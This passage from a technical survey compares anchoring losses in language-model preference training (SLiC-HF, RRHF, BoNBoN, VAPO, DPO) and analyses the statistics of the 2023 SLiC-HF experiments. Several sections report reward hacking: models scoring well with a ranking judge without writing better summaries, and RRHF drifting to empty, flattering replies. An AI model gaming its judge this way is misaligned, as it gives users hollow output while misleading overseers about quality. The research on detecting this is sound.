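|---|---|---|
| BART | 80.6 | 4.42 |
| BRIO | 65.9 | 4.45 |
| BRIDO | 75.5 | 4.55 |
| Human references | 48.6 | 4.43 |

By the first measure, the references are by far the least faithful texts. They also scored lowest on XSum, a set of BBC articles, with 15.1 against 20.3 for the base model. The references, BART and BRIO have almost the same G-Eval scores. The 32-point gap probably overstates the problem, because question-based measures may favour text that copies phrases from the article, as BART often does.

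Lee and colleagues' explanation for the unsupported content is still convincing. The CNN/DailyMail "summaries" are highlights that editors wrote to accompany an article, and each XSum summary is an article's opening sentence, removed from the text. Both can contain information that the rest of the article doesn't. Some highlights for opinion pieces begin with the author's name, which appears nowhere in the text the model receives. A model can make that name more probable only by guessing, so anchoring to such a reference rewards guessing.

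BRIO's low score seems to come mostly from using flawed references to rank candidates. Using them as an anchor did less harm, at least with weights like BRIO's. BART, which had trained on the same references with cross-entropy alone, scored highest in the table. BRIDO keeps BRIO's cross-entropy term on the references and changes only the ranking, and it recovers about two thirds of the points BRIO had lost.

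Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked whether human reference translations are "gold or gilded". They took 2,009 sentences per language pair from FLORES-200, a standard test set, and used two large evaluation models to compare the references with translations by GPT-4 and by ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model. The evaluation models saw only the source sentence and the translation being judged. For translation into English, they preferred ALMA's translation to the human reference in 73% and 60% of cases. For translation out of English, the figures were 42% and 35%.

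The difference between directions probably comes from how FLORES was made. Its sentences started as English text from Wikimedia sites, and translators then produced the other languages. In the into-English test, the "reference" is therefore the original sentence, and the "source" is a translation of it. Xu and colleagues give as their main example of a flawed reference "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", which they fault for not spelling out the name of Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council. Michel Martelly was Haiti's president, and the sentence most likely means that he had appointed a fifth council. The Chinese version says he was selected for the council, and GPT-4 translated that mistake faithfully. Where the references are human translations, they usually beat ALMA.

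This weakens the claim that models had overtaken human translators, but such a reference is still a poor target. A model that learns to produce the original English from the faulty Chinese learns to write something its input doesn't support, much as a summariser does when it learns to supply an author's name that isn't in the text it was given. An anchor's value depends on how well it fits the input the model will see.

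Xu and colleagues responded by using evaluation models to score the three texts. The highest-scoring text became both the preferred output and the target of the cross-entropy term, so a human reference served as the anchor only when it scored highest. This filters out references that the evaluation models can identify as bad, but the anchor loses the independence that made human text attractive.

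### From pretraining text to curated samples

The best-known anchor on human writing in a large model doesn't use references to the prompts at all. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse at public benchmarks such as SQuADv2 and DROP, which test reading comprehension. It added a term that kept ordinary pretraining text probable, giving an objective to maximise:

average of R(x, y) + γ × average of log P_trained(pretraining text).

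Here R(x, y) is the judge's score less the usual KL penalty. OpenAI set the penalty's weight β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement-learning episode. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, a suitable γ reversed the losses on the two benchmarks with little reduction in reward. Raising β instead reduced reward considerably and never fully restored the scores, probably because the KL penalty compares models on their answers to customers' prompts, which involve little reading comprehension, while pretraining text exercises a much wider range of skills. Labellers' preferences hardly changed with the pretraining term, so its benefit was on tasks the judge did not score. In the final models, the term reduced the losses on every benchmark tested, but scores on DROP, SQuADv2 and translation remained below those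 of the original GPT-3.

A version of this term was still in use in 2025, when Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* described an auxiliary loss on "hand-selected, high-quality samples" during reinforcement learning. The loss was intended to stop the model forgetting valuable data and overfitting to the limited set of training tasks. The report credits it with a substantial improvement in generalisation but gives no comparison with and without it. The report also doesn't identify who wrote the samples. People selected them, but a model may have written some of them, since K2's supervised data included large amounts of synthetic text that one model generated and another filtered.

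*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a related approach outside preference training. Its developers fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Super, an open model, on new material mixed with a subset of its original post-training data and with outputs from the unmodified model. Mixing data is mathematically close to adding an anchoring loss. If a fraction f of the examples is old material and every example counts equally, the old material has a weight of f/(1 − f) relative to the new, so one fifth old data corresponds to λ = 0.25. The developers used both kinds of target at once, and because Nvidia had published the original data, they could reuse texts the model had already been trained on.

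Such additions often don't last. Lambert observes that many regularisers other than the KL penalty appear in one model and are dropped from the next in the same line, once developers find a simpler setup that is stable without them.

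## Anchoring to the model's own best outputs

SLiC-HF uses the same comparisons to choose the best decode and to form the pairs for its ranking loss, so anchoring to the best decode is closely tied to the ranking.

### Eight decodes, seven pairs and one target

For each post, Zhao and colleagues sampled eight decodes, A to H, from the supervised model at temperature 0.7 with top-k = 40. The ranking model first compares A with B, C with D, E with F and G with H. Suppose A, C, E and G win, then A beats C and E beats G, and A beats E in the final. These matches give the seven preference pairs, and A becomes the anchor's target.

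As long as no pair has reached its margin, the gradient pushes a decode up by one unit for each pair in which it is preferred and down by one unit for each pair in which it is rejected.

| Decode | Times preferred | Times rejected | Push from ranking | Push from anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (winner) | 3 | 0 | +3 | +7λ |
| E (finalist) | 2 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| C and G | 1 each | 1 each | 0 | 0 |
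| B, D, F and H | 0 | 1 each | −1 each | 0 |

The 7λ assumes that all seven pairs are used in training and that each adds its own anchoring term, as the printed loss suggests. At λ = 1, A then gets a push of 10 at first, 3 from the ranking loss and 7 from the anchor. Once A is ahead of B, C and E by the margin, the ranking loss stops pushing it, but the anchor still contributes 7. If the anchor were a human reference instead, A would get a push of 3 at first and none later, apart from what it gains through wording it shares with the reference.

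The reward model variant scores each decode by the probability that the reward model gives to the word "Good", instead of running a tournament. Zhao and colleagues then sample eight pairs from the scored list. If all 28 possible pairs are equally likely, the top decode is the preferred output in two of the eight sampled pairs on average.

Drawing more decodes also reduces the overlap between the two terms. With 64 decodes, the winner is preferred in only six of the 63 pairs. Zhao and colleagues found little benefit from using 64 decodes instead of eight, but their eight-decode run has the same scores as their run anchored on human references. The experiment therefore seems to have tested the effect of more pairs, not of a better-selected target.

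### Where the anchor leads the model

The toy model that decides only whether a summary opens with "I" shows how this anchor differs from one on human references. Its supervised probability p of opening with "I" is 0.7, and an anchor on the references pulls p back to 0.7. If the judge always prefers summaries that open with "I", the best of eight samples opens with "I" with probability 1 − 0.3⁸, or 0.99993. An anchor on these best decodes starts with an upward pull of 0.3 and keeps raising p until it reaches 0.99993. If the judge has no preference about the opening, 70% of the best decodes open with "I" and the anchor holds p at 0.7.

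A best-decode anchor thus holds the model still where the judge has no preference and moves it where the judge has one. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, give the general form. Training on the winners among n samples has its optimum at the best-of-n distribution, which, if no two outputs tie, is

P_best-of-n(y | x) = n Q(y)ⁿ⁻¹ P_supervised(y | x).

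Here Q(y) is the share of the supervised model's outputs that the judge scores no higher than y. For n = 8, an output at the judge's median keeps about 6% of its original probability, one at the 90th percentile becomes 3.8 times as probable, and the best becomes eight times as probable. Outputs below about the 74th percentile become less probable.

The factor can't exceed n, so an output that the supervised model almost never produced stays rare at this optimum, however highly the judge rates it. A larger n loosens this limit. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) notes that as n grows, best-of-n keeps moving towards higher rewards and away from the original model, without converging to a fixed distribution.

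SLiC-HF departs from the formula in two ways. First, it samples at temperature 0.7, which already favours probable text. In the toy model, 77% of the decodes would open with "I" before any judging, so even with an indifferent judge the anchor would pull p from 0.70 to 0.77. Second, it has only one winner per post, which a model with enough capacity could memorise instead of learning the distribution it came from. The formula describes what the winners have in common across many posts.

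### What the model gains from its own text

The practical advantage is that the model can supply a best output for any post, so preference training can include posts with no human-written summary. The supervised stage still needs those summaries. Zhao and colleagues point out that preference training can use posts without them, but their own experiments ran on posts that had them.

Anchoring to the model's own best output also trains it on openings it uses. If the best decode for the beach post starts with "A 20-year-old man", the anchoring loss trains the model on the words that follow that opening, which anchoring to the young man's own TL;DR never does. Sampled targets also rarely contain the confident conflicts that occur in human text.

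*RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence that a model's own outputs can make better training text than supplied ones. RRHF combines a ranking loss with cross-entropy on the highest-scoring response in a set, whatever its source. The researchers trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model already tuned to follow instructions, on prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. Alpaca began with an average reward of −1.18. Training on four of its own outputs per prompt raised this to −1.08, while training on the dataset's two responses per prompt lowered it to −1.31.

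This doesn't isolate the effect of the anchor, because the ranking loss used the same texts. The judge also scored the dataset's responses lower, with the better of the dataset's two responses averaging −1.28, compared with −1.02 for the best of Alpaca's four. The trained models scored close to the best responses they were trained on, which led Yuan and colleagues to call RRHF a best-of-n learner.

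The same experiments show that the benefit of training on a model's own samples depends on the model. Three starting models all scored −1.31 when trained only on the dataset's responses. When Yuan and colleagues added four samples from each model, Alpaca scored −1.02 and a version of Alpaca fine-tuned on the preferred dialogues scored −1.19. LLaMA, the base model without instruction tuning, scored only −1.34 because its samples were poor, which left no good ones to select.

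### How the judge's errors enter the anchor

A judge that picks the best of several decodes tends to pick one it has overrated. Suppose the judge's score for a decode is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. If the judge picks the better of two decodes 73% of the time, about the accuracy of the SLiC-HF ranking model, its scores have a correlation of 0.67 with quality. With eight decodes to choose from, a perfect judge's pick would average 1.42 standard deviations above the model's mean quality, but this judge's pick would average only 0.95 above it. The SLiC-HF ranking model may be somewhat better than this, since the human labels used to measure its accuracy are noisy too.

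Judging errors that vary unpredictably from post to post mostly weaken the signal, because they contain no pattern for the model to learn. A consistent bias, such as a preference for length or flattery, is more dangerous because it recurs across the winning outputs. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) observes that best-of-n selection has the same objective as reinforcement learning without a penalty for drift. Only the limited number of samples prevents it from optimizing further for the judge's preferences.

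In SLiC-HF, when Zhao and colleagues continued supervised fine-tuning on the best decodes chosen by the ranking model, average length rose only to 28 words, close to that of the human references. It reached about 38 words only with the ranking loss.

### Winners alone teach slowly

If the anchor's optimum is already an improved model, a developer might drop the ranking loss and train only on the winners. Gui and colleagues tried this with Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, and saw only marginal improvement. In RRHF, removing the ranking loss left Alpaca at −1.14, compared to −1.03 with both terms and −1.18 before training, so the winners alone gave about a quarter of the gain. Zhao and colleagues had more success with winners alone, but report that the gain did not add to the gain from SLiC-HF. The two terms seem to train the model toward much the same behavior, and the ranking loss does so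 faster because it also uses the losing texts.

BoNBoN keeps training on the winners and adds a contrast between the best and worst of the n samples. The contrast is

( log[P(best)/P(worst)] − log[P_supervised(best)/P_supervised(worst)] − c )²,

where c is the average amount by which the log-ratio between best and worst changes in going from the supervised model to the best-of-n distribution. Gui and colleagues derive it as (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), which is 18.15 nats for n = 8. A similar calculation for two samples picked at random gives 7 nats. SLiC-HF's margin of 1 is much smaller, so most of its pairs would stop contributing long before the model reached the best-of-8 distribution.

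Used alone, the contrast lets both texts become less probable, and Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. Adding the cross-entropy on the winner prevents this. The best-of-n distribution minimises both terms, so the cross-entropy doesn't pull the model away from the contrast's minimum as a human-reference anchor would. Gui and colleagues gave the cross-entropy a weight of 0.005 and the contrast 0.995, which made their contributions to the loss roughly equal.

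On Reddit summaries and the Helpful and Harmless dialogues, BoNBoN improved on the supervised model while changing response length less than the methods it was compared with. DPO and a related method nearly doubled the average length in settings with a similar win rate. However, the same reward model relabelled the human preferences, ranked the samples and judged the results. Because its preferences were treated as correct, the experiment can't show whether the judge's errors do harm when they enter the anchor.

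*TreeBoN* (2024) lists other methods that train a model to reproduce best-of-n behaviour in a single sample, including one that minimises a KL divergence to the best-of-n distribution. Like BoNBoN, these methods are meant to generate the n samples once, during training, instead of at every request.

### Decodes drawn once and decodes refreshed

SLiC-HF draws all its decodes before preference training, so the anchor's target for a post never changes. A developer can instead draw new decodes from the model as it trains. These reflect what the model currently writes, but the target then changes as the model does.

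Repeated rounds of training can move the target far from the original model. If one round reproduced the best-of-8 distribution exactly, choosing the best of eight samples from that improved model in a second round would give the original model's best-of-64 distribution, and a third round would give best-of-512. An output could become at most eight times as probable as under the original model after one round, 64 times after two, and 512 times after three.

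Yuan and colleagues compared several schedules for RRHF. For every prompt, each schedule used four samples from Alpaca and the dataset's two responses. They measured perplexity with GPT-2, so a high value means text that GPT-2 predicts poorly.

| Samples | Average reward of the best training response | Reward after training | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn once | −0.95 | −1.02 | 14.75 |
| Redrawn for a second round | −0.77 | −0.96 | 14.31 |
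| Redrawn for a third round | −0.65 | −0.94 | 14.51 |
| Sampling model updated every 32 steps | not given | 0.34 | 63.78 |
| The same with a KL penalty | not given | −0.86 | 19.76 |

Redrawing the targets after a full round of training helped a little. The targets improved faster than the model, which fell 0.07 short of its best training responses in the first round and 0.29 short in the third. In a human comparison of the first two rounds, the second won 10 cases and tied the other 90.

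Updating the sampling model every 32 steps had a much larger effect. The reward jumped to 0.34, and the model began to write friendly, empty messages that thanked the user and offered more help. The loss included cross-entropy on the best response throughout, but this could not prevent the change, because an empty message became the target once the judge ranked it first.

Yuan and colleagues subtracted a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, from the judge's scores before ranking the responses. This made empty messages that the original model would rarely have written less likely to rank first and become the training target. However, the penalty required a frozen copy of the original model, which RRHF was meant to avoid. Refreshing the samples also increased training time on eight A100 GPUs from 4–6 hours to about 30 hours, although the shorter time excludes the 4–6 hours spent drawing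 samples beforehand.

The method in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a supervised-style term on the model's own recent samples in each round. This resembles anchoring to the model's best outputs and refreshing them each round, but the samples are described only as recent, with no mention of how a judge ranked them. The main loss also contains a ratio to a fixed reference policy, so the recent samples are not the only restraint on the model.

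### Best text from any source

Several methods related to SLiC-HF anchor on the top-ranked text, whether or not the model wrote it. RRHF can use responses from people or other models. Its loss, as printed, makes the anchor strong because the ranking term uses log-probability per token while the anchor uses the total. For a 50-token response, one pair has about a fiftieth of the anchor's influence. The ranking term also has no margin, so a pair stops contributing to the loss as soon as it is in the right order. Multiplying the ranking term by 10 or 100 gave worse results, whereas BRIO had done best with a weight of 100.

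*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces PRO, a method that trains on a whole ranked list of responses. PRO treats the top response as the positive example against all the others, then removes it and repeats with the next. The top response is also the target of a cross-entropy term, so it has the same double role as the winner in SLiC-HF. It usually came from the Helpful and Harmless dataset, Alpaca or ChatGPT, rather than from LLaMA-7B, the model being trained.

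Removing PRO's cross-entropy term had very different effects depending on the candidates:

| Candidates | BLEU with anchor | BLEU without | Reward with anchor | Reward without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset's two responses | 21.54 | 9.85 | 55.35 | 53.25 |
| With a third from Alpaca | 22.11 | 18.29 | 58.72 | 59.71 |
| With a third from ChatGPT | 23.07 | 21.84 | 67.97 | 67.84 |

BLEU measures overlap with a reference text, which here is presumably the dataset's preferred response. With only two candidates, that response is also the anchor's target, so BLEU drops sharply partly because the unanchored model is no longer trained directly on similar text. Reward changed much less, which suggests that the judge still scored the unanchored model's outputs fairly well. This pattern fits Song and colleagues' stated reason for including the term, which was to stop the model from gaining reward at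 the expense of text quality.

*SLIME* (2026) also gives the preferred response a separate cross-entropy term, so that training cannot widen the margin by making that response less probable. The response comes from the preference dataset and may have been written by another model, so the term doesn't bring the model being trained to its own best-of-n distribution.

### Correct answers as targets

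On problems with checkable answers, a verifier can replace the preference judge. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, used one to train the Qwen2.5-32B base model in mathematics. They sampled 16 answers to each of 512 problems at a time and trained with a form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. They added the negative log-probability of every correct sampled answer, averaged over tokens, to the PPO loss with a weight of 0.1.

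Yue and colleagues' model scored 60% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 54% when trained without the extra term. The AIME has 30 problems, so the gap is about two problems. Three runs of the complete method peaked at 60% or 61%, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they don't report repeated runs without the term.

The cross-entropy term can keep raising the probability of correct answers after the main PPO loss has stopped doing so, much as the anchor does in SLiC-HF, because it lacks two of PPO's limits. PPO reinforces an answer for doing better than expected, so a correct answer to a problem the model already solves reliably gets almost no reinforcement. PPO also stops raising a token's probability within an update once it has grown by a set proportion, here 28%.

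Yue and colleagues wanted to make the most of correct answers because they were scarce on hard problems. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) describes the term as keeping the model from drifting away from fluent language. That is plausible, but the AIME result doesn't test it, and the run began from a pre-trained model with no supervised stage from which to measure drift.

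*Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) reports a less successful reimplementation of VAPO on a 4-billion-parameter model. The model improved quickly, then levelled off after about 200 steps as its outputs became less varied. The researchers got better results when they kept only VAPO's method of assigning credit to tokens. They removed several components at once, so it is unclear whether the cross-entropy term caused the weaker results.

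A verifier avoids a preference judge's bias toward length or friendliness, but it can't supply a correct answer that the model never samples. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) handles this case by anchoring on a verified solution, which needn't be one of the model's own answers. The anchor is weighted most heavily early in training, when few of the model's attempts are correct. The paper recommends a starting weight between 2 and about 2.7 for eight attempts per problem. Its method excludes the verified solution from the main ranking loss to prevent conflicting gradients when the model's own answers match it. SLiC-HF, by contrast, uses the winning answer in both the ranking loss and the anchoring loss.

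## The experiment that compared the two anchors

Zhao and colleagues compared the two anchor targets on Reddit posts as part of their 2023 trials of SLiC-HF. They used about 117,000 posts for training, 6,000 for validation and 6,000 for testing. The summariser was T5-large, an open model with 770 million parameters. The two judges were 11-billion-parameter versions of T5 trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. After supervised fine-tuning, the summariser generated eight summaries per training post, and one of the judges ranked them. They then ran preference training with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a margin of 1, producing four models, one for each combination of judge and anchor target.

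Zhao and colleagues scored each model by having it summarise the validation posts using beam search with four beams. The ranking model then compared each summary with the human reference. The win rate is the percentage of posts for which the ranking model ranked the generated summary above the reference.

| Training | Anchor's target | Win rate | Words | ROUGE-1 / 2 / L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | – | 44.96% | 23.57 | 35.10 / 12.87 / 26.81 |
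| Fine-tuning on outputs labellers preferred | – | 51.65% | 31.22 | 33.02 / 11.27 / 24.57 |
| Fine-tuning on best decodes (reward model) | – | 63.24% | 27.69 | 35.31 / 12.41 / 26.21 |
| Fine-tuning on best decodes (ranking model) | – | 65.43% | 28.26 | 35.39 / 12.69 / 26.56 |
| SLiC-HF on the labellers' own pairs | Human references | 82.92% | 41.03 | 33.76 / 11.58 / 24.72 |
| SLiC-HF, reward model | Human references | 82.42% | 38.44 | 33.87 / 11.48 / 24.81 |
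| SLiC-HF, reward model | Best decodes | 83.52% | 38.58 | 34.07 / 11.59 / 24.92 |
| SLiC-HF, ranking model | Human references | 86.21% | 37.96 | 34.49 / 11.92 / 25.35 |
| SLiC-HF, ranking model | Best decodes | 85.51% | 37.50 | 34.69 / 12.03 / 25.54 |

Zhao and colleagues concluded that the choice of target "doesn't show much difference", and that SLiC-HF therefore works even without human references for the posts. The second claim is safer because both models anchored on best decodes beat the supervised model by about 40 points, a gain too large for any plausible measurement error to erase.

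The SLiC-HF paper also reports results for an 11-billion-parameter summariser, whose win rate rose from 62.34% after supervised fine-tuning to 96.10% after SLiC-HF. That model used only one anchor, apparently the human references, so the paper compares the two anchors on only one task and at one model size.

### How much the gaps could be chance

Anchoring to the model's own best outputs came out 1.10 points ahead when the reward model was the judge, but anchoring to human references came out 0.70 points ahead when the ranking model was the judge. This suggests that neither kind of target is better regardless of the judge.

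Suppose the ranking model scored all 6,000 validation posts. A win rate near 83% then has a standard error of

√(0.83 × 0.17 / 6000) ≈ 0.0049,

or about half a point. For the difference between two independent win rates, the standard error is 0.69 points in the reward-model pair and 0.64 in the ranking-model pair. The gaps are therefore 1.6 and 1.1 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2.

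The win rates are not independent, because all the models summarised the same posts, and a post with a terrible TL;DR is an easy win for any of them. If the results for two models had a correlation of 0.5 across posts, the gaps would grow to 2.3 and 1.6 standard errors, and the first would be significant. Zhao and colleagues published only the totals, so readers can't calculate the correlation from the paper. But each total also seems to come from a single training run. A second run with the data in a different order would give a somewhat different model, and the calculation above leaves out that variation.

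Averaging the two gaps puts best decodes ahead by 0.20 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.7 to 1.1 if the results are independent. This limits how much the choice of anchor could matter on average, at least by this measure. The experiment was also sensitive enough to detect an effect of the judge. Switching from the reward model to the ranking model added 3.79 points with human references as the anchor and 1.99 with best decodes, or 5.7 and 3.0 standard errors.

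### Neither anchor kept the summaries short

Average length grew by roughly 60%, from 23.57 words to about 38, in all four SLiC-HF models trained on the supervised model's decodes. The choice of anchor changed the average by less than half a word.

More surprisingly, the models anchored on best decodes scored higher on all three ROUGE measures with both judges, by 0.11 to 0.20 points. Anchoring on human references keeps those references probable, so it might be expected to produce summaries that share more words with them. Length doesn't explain the difference, because in the reward-model pair the best-decode model scored higher even though its summaries were slightly longer. One plausible reason is that the supervised model had already learned most of what it could from these references. Best decodes are also fairly close to the references in wording, since fine-tuning on best decodes left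 ROUGE-1 slightly above the supervised model's. The differences are too small to show that anchoring on best decodes brings a model closer to human text, but these results give no sign that anchoring on human references does either.

ROUGE scores only a model's output, but the reference anchor acts directly on the probability of the references. Measuring that probability on held-out posts would have shown whether the anchor was working. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) uses this measure for DPO without an anchor. Training raised the loss on human answers in every setting, even though people had written both answers in every pair. Zhao and colleagues did not report the equivalent figure for SLiC-HF, measure KL divergence from the supervised model, or sample several summaries per post to see how much they varied.

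### The judge scored models it had helped to train

In two of the four runs, the ranking model labelled the training pairs, picked the best decodes and scored the finished model. The best-decode anchor lost in that pair of runs, even though one would expect the setup to favour it, since its target was the text the ranking model ranked highest. It won in the pair where the reward model picked the decodes. Simple favouritism is therefore unlikely to explain the gaps. The reward model isn't fully independent of the ranking model, though, since it learned from the same human comparisons and probably shares some of its mistakes.

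A bigger worry is that a difference of about one point on the ranking model's scale may mean nothing to a reader. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used much the same set-up in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, with T5-large, the same Reddit task and a ranking model with the same 73.23% accuracy. The team included everyone who had worked on SLiC-HF. (The first author is not the Liu of BRIO.) They scored their models with three judges: the ranking model, a PaLM 2 model trained on the same human comparisons, and a larger PaLM 2 model prompted with a few worked examples instead of trained on the comparisons.

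When Liu and colleagues trained directly on the labellers' pairs, the ranking model scored the SLiC hinge loss above DPO, at 86.92% to 84.35%. The other judge trained on the comparisons also scored the hinge loss higher, at 79.76% to 76.09%, but the prompted judge put DPO ahead, at 67.72% to 60.54%. Liu and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, meaning the model had learned to score well with the ranking model without writing better summaries.

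Human raters preferred the lower-scoring model even when the gap was larger. With DPO's loss, the model trained on the supervised model's own samples scored 88.63% with the ranking model, compared with 84.35% for the model trained on the labellers' pairs. When raters saw a summary from each of these models alongside one from a third method, they chose the own-samples model's summary as the best of the three 10% of the time and the labeller-pairs model's 21%. A version of the hinge loss gave almost the same reversal. Since raters reversed a four-point lead, gaps of 0.70 and 1.10 points are very weak evidence of which anchor produces summaries that people prefer.

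### Human raters never compared the two anchors

Zhao and colleagues had people evaluate SLiC-HF summaries, but their main comparison included only one SLiC-HF model, which used the ranking model and best decodes. Crowd workers compared four summaries for each of 100 validation posts, with three workers per post and a majority vote.

| | Chosen as best | Average quality (1–5) | Judged factual |
|---|---|---|---|
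| Human reference | 13% | 3.17 | 94.16% |
| Supervised model | 5% | 3.10 | 94.85% |
| Fine-tuned on best decodes | 5% | 3.32 | 94.85% |
| SLiC-HF, best decodes as anchor | 73% | 3.82 | 96.56% |

Workers had no preference on the remaining 4% of posts. SLiC-HF's large lead over the reference supports the ranking model on big differences. Among the posts where workers chose one of those two summaries, SLiC-HF won 73 of 86, or 85%, very close to the 85.51% win rate the ranking model gave it. Length doesn't fully explain the lead, since SLiC-HF stayed ahead when Zhao and colleagues grouped summaries by length relative to the reference. The advantage in factual accuracy is much weaker. The percentages fit a total of 291 ratings rather than 300, which would make the lead only five to seven ratings.

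Adding the reference-anchored model would probably not have settled the question. In a comparison of two evenly matched models on 100 posts, the win rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Distinguishing a true 51–49 split from a tie at two standard errors takes about 10,000 posts.

Two more human evaluations compared SLiC-HF with the 6-billion-parameter model that Stiennon and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning. The 770-million-parameter SLiC-HF model won 66% to 34% when the ranking model ordered its training samples. It won 56% to 44% when the reward model ordered them, but that lead was not statistically significant. Its summaries were a few words longer in both cases, and at similar lengths the two approaches did about equally well. The paper doesn't specify which anchor either SLiC-HF model used.

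### The missing anchor weight

The value of λ was not reported, so a small difference between targets is hard to interpret. With a low λ, neither target would have had much influence, and the models would have come out alike whatever the texts contained. If λ was around 1, as the rule from their earlier work implies, the similarity is stronger evidence about the texts themselves.

Liu and colleagues directly tested the anchor's weight in their 2023 follow-up. Their notation suggests that the target was the human reference, but they don't name the target in the results.

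| Anchor weight | Win rate, prompted judge | Win rate, ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.34% | 90.15% |
| 0.5 | 67.64% | 90.45% |
| 5 | 67.79% | 90.25% |
| 50 | 67.84% | 90.83% |
| 500 | 67.44% | 90.06% |

They saw no significant benefit and dropped the anchor. The prompted judge's scores vary by only 0.50 points, and two tables in the paper list scores from this judge that differ by 0.51 points (69.02% and 68.51%) for what appears to be the same model. The ranking model's scores vary by 0.77 points with no trend, slightly more than the 0.70-point gap between targets in SLiC-HF.

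These results are oddly flat, however. At a weight of 500, training on the printed loss should be little more than fine-tuning on the target. Liu and colleagues also multiply the log-probabilities in the hinge by 0.05, which weakens the ranking loss further. Fine-tuning on best decodes alone reached 74.84% in the same study, and more training on the human references should have left the model close to its supervised starting point. Neither is consistent with a win rate of 90.06%. The code may have applied the weight to something much smaller than the loss in the formula, in which case the anchor may have been weak at every setting.

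The result at zero doesn't depend on the scale. A model with no anchor did as well as any of the others, so the anchor seems to have contributed little to measured quality on this task. The choice of target therefore plausibly mattered little in SLiC-HF too, but this doesn't show that the two kinds of text are equally good anchors where an anchor is needed.

Values of λ are also hard to compare across papers. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tested five weights from 0.01 to 0.5 for an anchor on the preferred answer in DPO and found that 0.03 worked best. At 0.5, the weighted anchor roughly equalled the DPO loss at the start of training, which is log 2, or 0.69, so the unweighted anchor must have been about 1.4 nats. The total for a whole answer to a chat prompt would normally be far higher, which suggests that the anchor was averaged per token. A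 weight of 0.03 on a per-token average is much weaker than 0.03 on the log-probability of the whole text, so this result is of little use for choosing λ in SLiC-HF.

### Later work has not repeated the comparison

There seems to be no published replication, and no later experiment that trains the same model with both kinds of anchor. Much of the later work changed the anchor without testing the change. The SLiC-HF formulas in *SimPO* (2024) and *RePO* (2025) use the preferred output as the anchor. *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* (2023) describes the anchor as an output of the supervised model but doesn't mention that a judge ranked it first.

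The experiments in *SimPO* come closest to retesting the model's own best outputs as the anchor. In one set-up, two instruction-tuned models each wrote five answers per prompt, and a ranking model picked the best and the worst. The best answer became the preferred answer, and so the anchor's target. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares answers to user requests, SLiC-HF raised the length-controlled win rate of Mistral-7B from 17.1% to 24.1%, but raised Llama-3-8B's only from 26.0% to 26.9%. DPO reached 26.8% with Mistral and 40.3% with Llama on the same data. In a second set-up, the models trained on ready-made answers from UltraFeedback, and SLiC-HF raised Mistral's win rate from 8.4% to 10.9% and Llama's from 6.2% to 12.3%. The two set-ups used different starting models, so the difference in gains can't be attributed to the anchor, and neither set-up included human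 references.

*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) compares anchors other than these two. With Llama2-7B, a KL penalty over the model's whole output distribution gave a higher win rate than three terms computed only on answers in the dataset, one of which was an anchor on the preferred answer.

Another line of work removes the target text altogether. Liu and colleagues proposed a hinge loss that divides each output's probability by the probability a frozen supervised model gives it:

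max(0, 1 − γ log[ P(y⁺)/P_frozen(y⁺) ] + γ log[ P(y⁻)/P_frozen(y⁻) ]).

In this version, γ sets the scale, and a pair reaches its margin when the log-ratio between its outputs is 1/γ above its value under the supervised model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) calls this version simply "the SLiC loss". Researchers who use it don't need to choose an anchor text, which may be one reason the 2023 comparison has had no follow-up.

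## Keeping preferred answers probable in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, has become the usual way to train a model on a fixed set of preference pairs. Although its loss contains a frozen supervised model, the preferred answer, y⁺, often becomes less probable during training. Several teams have added the negative log-likelihood of y⁺ to the loss to prevent this. This term is SLiC-HF's anchoring loss with y⁺ as the target. When the model itself wrote y⁺, experiments with this term are indirect evidence about best-decode anchors.

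### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a high reward minus β times the KL divergence from a frozen supervised model. For any reward function r, the model that does best at this is

P(y | x) = P_frozen(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log( P(y | x) / P_frozen(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

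Every model therefore corresponds to a reward function, and a developer can fit that function to the pairs directly, without training a separate reward model. Z(x) is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels from the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the ordinary reward-model loss gives

DPO loss = −log σ(m), where

m = β log( P(y⁺ | x) / P_frozen(y⁺ | x) ) − β log( P(y⁻ | x) / P_frozen(y⁻ | x) ).

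Training starts with m = 0 and a loss of 0.69. A pair's influence fades as m grows, and β determines how far the gap between the pair's two log-probabilities must widen for m to reach a given value. For m to reach 3, the gap must widen by 30 nats at β = 0.1 and by 300 nats at β = 0.01.

### A perfect loss with a worse model

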